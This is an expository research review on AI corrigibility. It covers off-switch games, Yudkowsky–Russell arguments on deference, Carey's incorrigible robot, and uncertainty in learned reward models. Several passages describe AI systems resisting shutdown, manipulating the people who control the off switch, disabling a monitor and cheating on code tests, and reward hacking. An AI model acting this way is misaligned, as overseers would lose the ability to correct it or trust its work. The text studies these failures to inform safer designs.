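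*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk at low stakes to see whether it would also do so at astronomically high stakes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that the habit partly carried over. They tried a different method, writing a description of a risk-averse character that included Forethought's utility curve and training four models to behave as if they always had the description in view. The trained preference carried over strongly to choices about computing time in two of the models, but more weakly to choices about lives saved or another person's money, which are closer to what U measures. One model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

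Agents can also acquire attitudes to risk that nobody intended. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies agents whose resources can run out and finds that the prospect of running out can make them seek or avoid risk against the interests of the people they serve.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured existing models' attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In one test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. Most of the newest models were close to neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was extremely risk-averse and often refused to choose. They worry that leading models may be moving towards one extreme or the other. But all their bets had even odds, so the results don't show how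 these models would treat a 1% chance of disaster. They also didn't try to separate a dislike of risk from a curved utility function.

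## Learning that ends deference, and learning that goes wrong

After a year of booking hotels for Harriet, Robbie has seen her accept some and refuse others, so he gains less by asking her than he did at the start. If he has learned what she wants, she loses little when he stops asking. But evidence can also make him confident of something false, and he then stops asking when she most needs the chance to refuse.

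### How evidence narrows a belief

Suppose Robbie has a Gaussian belief about a hotel's utility U, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Harriet occasionally comments on the hotel, and each remark gives Robbie an estimate of U whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the variance of his belief after n remarks is 1/(n + 1), so the standard deviation falls to 1/2 after three remarks and 1/3 after eight. If the remarks happen to leave the mean at 1, Δ, the gain from asking a rational human, falls from 0.083 at the start to 0.004 after three remarks and 0.0001 after eight. Cutting the standard deviation to a third has therefore reduced the gain by a factor of about 650.

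How fast Δ falls as a belief narrows depends on the belief's shape. Here the mean is always 1, and Student's t has three degrees of freedom:

| Standard deviation | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| 1/2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 1/3 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0037 |

The last two columns are for a belief that keeps its shape as it narrows, but often the shape will change. If Harriet's remarks have Gaussian errors, Bayes' rule multiplies Robbie's starting belief by a Gaussian curve, which cuts off any heavy tails. Wide tails survive if he thinks all the remarks could be wrong together. For example, he might think there is a 1% chance that she described another hotel of the same name. If she did, he has learned nothing about this hotel, and his starting belief still applies. That possibility alone keeps Δ above 0.01 × 0.083, or about 0.0008, however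 many remarks he hears.

The figure of 0.0001 also applies only if the mean stays at 1. Before he hears the eight remarks, Robbie should expect Δ to be about 0.013 afterwards, because some possible remarks would bring the mean close to zero, where asking is most valuable. He therefore expects to gain 0.070 of the original 0.083 by acting on what he hears, without deferring, and the remaining 0.013 by asking afterwards.

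If Robbie's uncertainty has separate peaks, it can persist however much of this evidence he sees. Consider the plan that is worth about +1 with 95% probability and about −10 with 5%. If both theories of what Harriet wants predict the same behaviour in every situation Robbie has seen, Bayes' rule leaves the 5% unchanged, and Δ stays at 0.5. For example, if she has always chosen cheap hotels on work trips, she may be saving money, or her employer may have a spending limit. Robbie can't learn which from a hundred more work trips, but he can from her first holiday, when her employer's limit doesn't apply. He has a reason to keep asking until one of her answers shows him which theory is right.

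### The option of staying on to learn

The robot in the off-switch game can act, ask or switch itself off. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that an AI could also avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about what the humans want, and then act on its conclusions. Once it has done this, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. An AI that can foresee this may resist shutdown now to reach that point.

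When there is only one action to decide on and the human is rational, the robot gains nothing by disabling its off switch and then learning what the human wants. Suppose Robbie disables his switch, learns the exact value U of the hotel in Russell's example by watching Harriet, and books it only if U is positive. He gets 18 on average, the same as he would get by asking her. He has a reason to prefer disabling the switch only if Harriet might answer wrongly or if shutdown would lose something besides the booking, such as his help with everything else.

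The earlier example of two goals has such a loss. Action A is worth 10 under one goal and −10 under the other, action B is the reverse, and a refusal switches Robbie off. Proposing A is worth 5. Staying on, finding out which goal Harriet has, and then taking the right action is worth 10 under either goal. Robbie doesn't know whether A or B is good, but he is sure that learning first is good, so Δ for that plan is zero. If she might refuse the plan by mistake, he does better not to ask. The plan beats proposing A as long as he correctly identifies her goal more than 75% of the time.

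Learning therefore works like a compromise that does well under every theory. The robot can be uncertain about each action without being uncertain about a plan that resolves that uncertainty first.

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would not defer to humans even at the beginning. It can predict that, once it has seen all the evidence, it will want to run things without human interference, and an agent that follows Bayes' rule acts now on whatever it can predict. The AI only needs to expect that it will prefer to have stayed switched on, whatever it learns.

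### Could the AI be unable to learn?

Yudkowsky considers blocking the argument by making the AI believe it can't learn the humans' values by observation, but finds that this undermines the original reason for deferring. The AI was supposed to accept shutdown because humans, left to themselves, would do things that fit the correct utility function. If so, what they do depends on which function is correct, and the AI can learn by watching them.

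If the humans' behaviour is ambiguous because it is fairly good under every remaining theory, the AI could probably do things that are even better under all of them, and it would prefer those to shutting down.

The last kind of uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, and no observation can resolve it. It gives Robbie no reason to ask Harriet, because she can't tell him anything about it, so he acts on the average value as if he were certain of it. Uncertainty that she can resolve does give him a reason to defer, but he may be able to resolve it himself by studying her.

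### Is staying on harmless?

Stuart Russell disputed the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He pointed out that in the off-switch game, "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action the robot can propose. If that action is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to worry about it. If it might cause harm, because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask before continuing.

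The size of that reason depends on the expected loss. Suppose that staying on to learn is worth 10 with 98% probability and −100 with 2%, because the robot might be doing harm it can't see. The expected gain is 9.8 and the expected loss is 2, so the robot gains 2 by asking a rational human. It still asks a human who errs at a constant rate, as long as that rate is below 17%. Learning first is no longer a safe bet once the robot gives some weight to serious harm along the way.

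Russell also objects that the examples describe an AI that is completely certain of something terrible, which he says could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except, for instance, paperclips in one of three colours. Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't need to be certain. It stops looking for evidence once the expected benefit of more evidence is smaller than the penalty for obtaining it, and it can foresee when that will happen. For example, after eight remarks Robbie still believes there is about a 1 in 740 chance of a loss, but a penalty of 0.001 for asking would be enough to stop him.

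For very large harms, however, that reply works only if the robot gives the harm almost no probability. If a robot gave a 1 in 10,000 chance to a theory in which its plan was worth −1,000,000, and otherwise expected the plan to do a great deal of good, asking a rational human would still raise its expected value by 100. It would act without asking only if it gave such theories a far lower probability, or if it thought the human's judgment was poor.

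Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people now know how to state would give the AI an average utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything of value. Russell is much less worried about small errors. He argues that if the AI's final function differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. *Astral Codex Ten* concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

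### Whether this is a separate problem

Some defenders of reward uncertainty reply that fully updated deference isn't a strong objection, because it just combines other problems. Suppose the AI's starting belief gives some probability to the humans' true values, and the AI refuses to shut down because it expects to serve those values better than the humans would on their own. Either it is right, and shutdown would have been bad for them, or it has made a mistake, which more capable AIs should do less often. They argue that the remaining problems are the difficulty of writing a starting belief that includes the true values and the competitive disadvantage of building systems that handle their own uncertainty carefully.

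Critics accept much of this but think it concedes the main point. People want AI systems to be corrigible because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that would reach the right values even with unlimited data. They hoped that an uncertain AI would accept correction when the procedure was flawed. If its uncertainty protects them only when the procedure is sound, they still have to write a sound one, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. A more intelligent AI wouldn't fix the flaw either, because the procedure determines what the AI counts as evidence about values, and the AI would be making no mistake by that standard.

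The critics are right about the endpoint of learning, but their argument applies less to the period before it. A robot that still has much evidence to learn from may have good reasons to ask humans for guidance, and people could use that time to improve the learning procedure. How much this helps depends on whether the science of human preferences can advance as fast as the systems that rely on it.

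Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler to write than the values themselves. If someone found a rule that reliably led to the right answer, the AI would be safe without an off switch. If the rule was flawed, the AI would resist changes to it just as it would resist changes to a fixed goal. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that expects its own reasoning about values to go wrong even after allowing for that possibility. He compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus, where Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

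Learning the humans' values also doesn't remove all the uncertainty that matters to a decision. *The Veto Variable* counts an agent as settled only if it expects that being overruled would neither give it evidence about its goal nor catch its errors in pursuing that goal. A robot that knew exactly what Harriet liked could still defer if it expected to make mistakes about hotels.

If the agent is settled in both respects, even a goal of human welfare may not protect the off switch. It has no reason to destroy the people it cares about, but the paper argues that it could still gain by making sure nobody ever uses their power to stop it. That power may belong to only a few people. If ten people held it and the agent cared equally about eight billion, manipulating those ten would at worst affect about one part in 800 million of the welfare it cares about, and a small improvement in everyone else's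 welfare would outweigh that.

### Confident and wrong

A belief can also narrow around the wrong value. Suppose Robbie learns about a hotel from Harriet's comments after weekday stays, but she now wants to go at the weekend, when a nightclub opens next door. His belief about the stay's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/3, but the weekend stay is worth −2 to her, nine standard deviations below his mean. He calculates that asking would gain 0.0001, when it would actually save her a loss of 2. More weekday comments would narrow his belief further and make him even less inclined to ask.

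Robbie's model is misspecified because it doesn't distinguish weekdays from weekends. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how much damage an even simpler error can do. In Ryan Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. The robot has the correct reward function in 90% of cases, but in the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes it believe the risky action is worth either +2 or +54.

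The error and the harmful case occur together 5% of the time. In those cases the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9. The human therefore loses on average, whatever strategy she follows.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. These are the two beliefs about the risky action:

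| | Possible values | Standard deviation | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward function | +2 or −50 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| Sign error | +2 or +54 | 26 | 28 | 0 |

The faulty robot is as uncertain as the working one, by the usual measure, but it assigns no probability to its action being harmful. Its Δ would be zero with a rational human. But Carey's robot assumes that the human occasionally chooses at random, so its Δ is slightly negative and it prefers to ignore her.

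The human's order to shut down doesn't change the faulty robot's belief. Under both values that the robot considers possible, the best order would be to continue, so it can explain the shutdown order only as one of her random mistakes. Such a mistake is equally likely under either value.

The faulty robot would have stopped if it had been slightly uncertain about its own programming. Suppose it gave a 10% probability to a sign error, and so a 5% probability to −50, and the human wrongly orders a shutdown 0.5% of the time. Her order would then raise the probability of −50 from 5% to about 91%, and the robot would stop. By the same calculation, it would stop if its initial probability of a sign error were anything above about 0.6%.

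Carey doubts that designers could make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, because exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations, and any error they failed to allow for could make the robot ignore correction. The theorems about deference assume that the robot reaches the correct posterior, so they don't guarantee that it would defer in such cases.

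### Building the shutdown in

Carey also considers a robot that always shuts down when told to, whatever it believes. The human first orders the safe action. A working robot obeys, for a payoff of 1. A faulty one tries to take the risky action, so she shuts it down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the robot has to pass through a state where she can shut it down. Carey tries several variations in which it can avoid that state:

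| How the designers handle shutdown | Best average payoff for the human |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is compulsory, but the robot can avoid the switch | Negative |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because even a working robot shuts down |
| Shutdown pays what the robot would otherwise expect, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Positive |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | Negative |

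The last two rows use a simple version of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate an AI for being switched off so that it has no preference either way. Whether the robot defers then depends on a trivial detail, such as whether it could use the switch's parts for something else. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent and have it defer in every tie, but then it would defer whenever shutdown was possible and have little autonomy left.

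### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues tested milder errors, where the robot's model leaves out features that a person cares about or includes extra ones. In their simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. They use "autonomy advantage" to mean how much more a robot that infers her preferences gains, on average, than one that obeys her. As the robot learned, this advantage rose and its obedience fell, until it followed her only when she gave the best possible order.

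If the robot's model lacked some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less often than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could then be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but in the long run it still gained the full advantage of using its own judgment.

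If Robbie's model of what Harriet wants in a hotel includes price and comfort but not noise, he is in effect certain that noise doesn't matter to her. When she turns down a cheap, comfortable hotel above a bar, he thinks she has made a mistake. If his model includes an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the curtains, he will follow her orders while he learns whether it matters to her. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of extra features. But they added features to a model that already contained the right ones, and a designer who doesn't know what is missing can't be sure that a longer list will include it.

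They also propose a test that a robot could run on itself. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it works out which preferences would make that order most probable and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under those preferences. If its model is sound, its choice should almost always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. In the simulations, the test helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

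Carey points out that some errors would pass the test. Suppose Robbie's booking system records both smoking and non-smoking rooms as "room". Harriet always asks for a non-smoking room, Robbie predicts "room" every time, and his model appears perfect. Once the trial period is over, he books smoking rooms. If the two actions he couldn't tell apart were shutting down and staying on, he could ignore every order to shut down without noticing any disagreement.

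### Designs that don't rely on uncertainty

If a robot's belief about U can be too narrow or leave out the truth, designers may prefer a robot that accepts shutdown whatever it believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The first goal gives +1 for asking and −1 for acting without approval or shutting down unprompted. Its weight is large enough to outweigh any gain from the task, which is possible only because the task's value is bounded.

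Such an agent always asks, regardless of Δ. Carey's faulty robot would ask too, and a human who knew that the risky action was harmful could stop it. But the agent asks just as readily when Δ is 0.0001 as when it is 8, and it asks even people who are likely to answer badly. The paper proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can be fully corrigible and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, the paper has to assume that the human stops every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is safe.

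The guarantee weakens if the agent has to learn the five goals from data. The paper's upper limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. Current measures of honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and would need more development for agents that work for hours with other software. The paper also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

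Benavoli and colleagues explain why a finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction isn't enough. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 60 but not two, and an AI might have any number of tasks to finish. An infinite bonus would outweigh them all, but then the AI couldn't rank one task above another, because infinity plus 60 equals infinity plus 10. They propose giving obedience lexical priority, which avoids both problems because the AI considers the tasks only when its options are equal on obedience.

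Benavoli and colleagues don't expect an AI to learn this rule reliably from examples of human preferences. If most of the examples omitted the person's instruction, the AI would learn to bring about its own shutdown or to prevent it, depending on which outcome those examples favoured. Designers would therefore have to build the priority in, and Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to do that. They think the rule suits shutdown because the instruction is clear, provided people have made sure that shutting down is safe, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot on board when the autopilot goes off. Vaguer rules cause more trouble. For example, an AI that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk.

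*Corrigibility Transformation* changes the agent's goal instead. Suppose an agent values the direct route to its target at 10 if it ignores any shutdown signal on the way and at 5 if it obeys. A detour to disable the signal is worth 9, so an agent that has to obey signals will take the detour. The transformation first lets the agent refuse a signal without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. It then scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, so the direct route scores 10 and the detour 9. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting the signal. The agent now does best by taking the direct route and shutting down if it receives the signal. It receives each score when it chooses, before the consequences occur, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

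The paper also includes a test in which three language models were given a description of the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the original goal and 1% of the time under the transformed one. They still cheated in about 92% of cases. An agent that accepts correction can therefore keep doing the wrong thing until someone corrects it, and according to the paper, it may do serious damage first. It would also accept harmful changes from anyone who controlled the approved channel.

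The transformation also doesn't make the agent ask about anything. It only removes the reason to resist, and it discourages interfering with the switch only when interfering has a downside. In the last of Carey's variations, where the robot gains slightly by avoiding the switch, the transformed goal would still favour avoiding it.

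## Whether learned reward models give beliefs that support deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain needs a belief about U. Developers usually learn what people want by training a reward model on people's choices, but the model usually outputs a single score rather than probabilities over possible values. The score also doesn't establish whether people would rather have the system switched off.

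### One score from many comparisons

To collect the data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, sets out the standard assumption about these choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

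1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic curve of the noisily rational human with β = 1. A lead of 1 means people prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the best-scoring one.

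The 73% describes how people choose if the scores are right, not how likely the scores are to be right. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training provides no measure of uncertainty. A score based on thousands of similar comparisons looks the same as a guess about an answer unlike any in the data. A robot that treats the score as correct therefore has no reason to ask a human.

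### The missing zero

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores would fit the data equally well if developers added 100 to all of them. People compare answers to the same prompt, so developers could even add a different amount for each prompt without changing the fit. A score of 3 for Robbie's booking therefore doesn't mean that Harriet prefers the booking to switching him off.

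The choices don't fully determine the scale either. Doubling both the stakes and the human's noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the scores measure value in units of her noise. Benavoli and colleagues note that noiseless choices reveal her utility only up to a non-decreasing transformation. In that case, the robot can learn her ranking of risottos but not how much more she likes one than another, so it can't tell whether Δ is larger than the burden of asking her.

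To recover the sign of U, a robot has to score both the plan and the off state with the same model and prompt, then subtract the off state's score from the plan's. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot does this by learning the utility of both a new recipe and the human's old one. For an AI agent, the data would have to include choices such as whether a person would rather the agent had sent an email or been switched off before sending it. Comparisons between two versions of the email don't show whether the person prefers either one to switching the agent off.

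The robot must also be uncertain about U itself, the difference between the plan's score and the off state's score. Suppose one reward model scores a plan at 10 and the off state at 7, and another scores them at 2 and −1. Their scores for the plan differ by 8, but both give U = 3. *RewardUQ* warns that arbitrary constants like this shift of 8 can inflate the apparent uncertainty, and its training method includes a penalty that keeps scores near zero.

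A designer who calculates Δ from the spread of the plan's score alone can get a value that is too low or too high. Suppose the plan's score and the off state's score each have a Gaussian belief with a standard deviation of 2, and the plan leads by 1 on average. If the errors in the two scores are independent, U has a standard deviation of 2.8 and Δ is 0.70. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of U is 0.9 and Δ is 0.06. The designer would calculate a Δ of 0.40 in both cases.

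### Thirty preferences and four posteriors

Benavoli and colleagues simulated a robot that does score both options. They drew 1,000 utility functions from a Gaussian process, which is a way of generating random smooth curves, and produced 30 noisy preferences from each. The robot used the preferences to estimate the utility function, then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The researchers compared four ways of representing what it had learned:

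| Method | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | The single most probable utility function |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian centred on that function, with a width that depends on how sharply the probability falls around it |
| Expectation propagation | A Gaussian whose mean and variance approximately match those of the posterior |
| Skewed posterior | Samples from the full posterior, which is lopsided |

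The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the one with the skewed posterior came closest to the best choices. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty. They treat the point estimate as equivalent to an ordinary neural network.

The first result was inevitable, because the simulated human makes mistakes and the robot with the point estimate is certain of her utility. The small differences between the other three methods are more informative, but the conditions were favourable, since the true utilities were smooth and the robot started with the right kind of belief about them and about the human's noise.

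The simulation also leaves out the beliefs that are hardest to approximate. Once the smoothness of the curves is fixed, a Gaussian starting belief combined with this kind of evidence always gives a posterior with one peak and light tails. The robot therefore never faces a case like the plan with a 5% chance of −10, where fitting a Gaussian to the main peak removed the robot's reason to ask.

### What a very high score is worth

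In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

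Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search couldn't rule out much higher scores.

These are the tails of scores across many outputs, like scores for a thousand hotels, rather than the tails of a belief about one output. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because a score is the true value plus an error, and a heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed too.

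The tail of the error matters most when an agent picks the highest-scoring action. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about this, both assuming that the error is independent of the true value. In Theorem 5, the error has heavy tails and the true value has much lighter ones. If you keep only outputs that score above a threshold, their average true value approaches the average of all outputs as the threshold rises without limit. In Theorem 6, the error has tails lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit. The average true value of the selected outputs then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

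A calculation shows what this means for deference. Suppose the true values of possible plans, relative to switching off, follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are either Gaussian or Student's t with three degrees of freedom. After seeing a plan's score, a robot that knows all this has the following belief:

| Score | Gaussian errors: mean of U | Δ | Student's t errors: mean of U | Δ |
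|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.000002 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | Practically 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

At a score of 2, the shape of the errors hardly matters. At 20, the robot that expects Gaussian errors is certain that its plan is excellent. The robot that expects heavy-tailed errors concludes that the score is almost entirely error, because a huge error is far more likely than a huge true value. Its Δ is approaching 0.40, the value for a random plan, so it has more reason to ask about a plan that scores 20 than about one that scores 6, while a robot that takes the scores at face value doesn't ask about either.

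Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they usually aren't in practice. They give an example in which mediocre outputs have Gaussian errors and all other outputs have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value, but the highest scores still go to mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues suggest a similar dependence explains why true quality fell as optimisation increased in earlier experiments.

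Even a limited search can cause trouble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies an agent that generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. With v = 1, that limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. A robot that didn't correct for having picked its plan by score could overestimate U by about that much.

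### Adding a posterior

The most common way to attach a belief to a reward model's score is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained with different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The spread of their scores serves as the uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats each member as a rival hypothesis about the reward, which corresponds to the earlier picture of one peak for each theory. It then averages over the hypotheses to get a single score, which no longer shows how much a robot could gain by asking.

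A small ensemble of reward models can easily miss a rare disaster. The plan worth +1 with 95% probability and −10 with 5% has a Δ of 0.5. Suppose each of five members learns one of the two values, independently and with the right probabilities. In 77% of such ensembles, no member learns −10, so the robot sees no reason to ask. If exactly one member learns −10, the robot puts the chance of disaster at 20% and Δ at 0.8. With ten members, 60% of ensembles still miss the disaster.

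A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It fits a Gaussian around the best weights, making it wider where other weights would explain the data almost as well. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes applying this to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Another version covers only the last layer, which turns a list of numbers z describing the answer into a score. In the method that *RewardUQ* tests, the standard deviation of the score is

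√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where the matrix H adds up the differences between the pairs of answers that people compared. The result is large when z varies in a way that those pairs didn't. For deference, z should be the difference between the descriptions of the plan and the off state. The belief is Gaussian, so the earlier formula gives Δ directly. A confident robot will then have almost no reason to ask, because the method assumes thin tails whatever the data are like.

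*RewardUQ* compares this last-layer method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model to produce varying scores. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and larger models tended to be overconfident. Two of the models predicted the probability that people would prefer one answer to another with an average error of less than ten percentage points. That may be accurate enough for ranking answers, but the decision about the plan worth +1 or −50 depended on whether the chance of disaster was 0.1% or 1%. An average error of a few points is little evidence of how accurate a model is at such small probabilities.

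A reward model can also predict a whole distribution of possible rewards. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one to output quantiles, such as the values that the true reward has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of falling below. They use separate calibration data to choose an interval that should contain the true reward with, say, 90% probability.

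Their method picks the shortest suitable interval. For the plan worth +1 or −10, the shortest 90% interval lies entirely around +1. This interval would be correctly calibrated but would give the robot no reason to ask. The full set of quantiles could reveal the peak at −10 if it included levels below 5%. Pan and colleagues' guarantee for individual answers also assumes that the distribution has a single peak.

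### Caution in place of a question

Most of these methods use the uncertainty to make training more cautious. Pan and colleagues give less weight to answers with wide intervals, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds the uncertainty into the language model's training. Hahami and colleagues analyse three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one number: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They show that each rule is a special case or an approximation of one formula for pessimism, and that the variance rule is exact only for a Gaussian belief.

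They illustrate the rules with ten reward models, eight that score a suspicious answer highly and two that flag it. Suppose the answer is a plan, and the eight put U at +1 while the two put it at −3. The mean is 0.2, so a robot using the mean goes ahead. The minimum is −3, so a robot using the minimum drops the plan. Subtracting 2.5 times the variance from the mean gives −6.2, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Asking a rational human would be worth 0.8, or 0.6 more than going ahead, but none of the rules includes that option. A pessimistic score, like strong aversion to the worst outcomes, makes a robot more likely to switch itself off, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to ask.

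### Errors that every model shares

The spread of an ensemble's scores reflects only the errors on which its members differ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same outputs. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. If every member overrates an answer by 5, the scores are the same as if the answer were better by 5 and scored without error.

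Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models has a shared error with a variance of 4, and each member adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The variance between members is about 0.9 on average, but the variance of the error in their mean score is 4.1. If the mean estimate of U is 2 and the robot starts with no other information, using the spread between members gives a Δ of 0.006, while the correct figure is 0.17. Adding a hundred more members would barely improve the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty.

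Detecting the shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab warn against relying on one stronger AI judge, because its mistakes look exactly like errors that all the others share. They suggest combining two checks that work differently, such as an exact test and a separate judge. Human verdicts could also provide outside evidence, but a robot that trusts its ensemble's agreement would seldom ask for them.

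Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments helps less than it would if they were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. If a wrong verdict meant a loss of 10, a robot that assumed independence would put the expected loss from trusting a unanimous verdict at 0.001, when it was 0.9. Kohli found a similar lack of independence on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose between two answers.

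In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open models judging factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by presenting a claim and its opposite, since two models that accept both statements have each made a mistake. A designer could similarly ask whether a plan is better than shutdown and then whether shutdown is better than the plan. This check would miss cases where the models were consistently wrong.

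Shared errors may also be biased in one direction. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted unfinished work, and this was the most common error for every judge. An agent using such judges would overestimate the value of its own work. If it was already inclined to act, it would underestimate the expected loss, which Δ depends on.

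### When people disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people, but Robbie serves one person, Harriet. Suppose people prefer a certain booking to switching Robbie off 60% of the time. They may all be nearly indifferent, so little is at stake, or the booking may be worth 10 to 60% of people and −10 to the other 40%. In the second case, if Robbie doesn't know which group Harriet belongs to, booking has an expected value of 2, asking has an expected value of 6, and Δ is 4. The Bradley–Terry model gives the booking a lead of 0.41 in both cases, so Robbie can't use that lead to tell them apart.

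Hahami and colleagues point out that training labels often omit how sure people were. A preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99% confidence, which makes the model's probabilities less accurate. They recommend keeping the confidence levels and using a training method that rewards accurate probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that annotators usually have to choose one of two answers even if they find them incomparable.

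Some reward models predict a variance as well as a mean. *RewardUQ* describes this variance as noise in the reward, separate from uncertainty due to limited data. When the variance comes from disagreement among annotators, more data from the same group wouldn't remove it. But this may be the most useful uncertainty for Robbie to have, because Harriet can resolve it with one answer. Variance from annotators' careless mistakes isn't useful in this way, and a single variance doesn't distinguish mistakes from disagreement.

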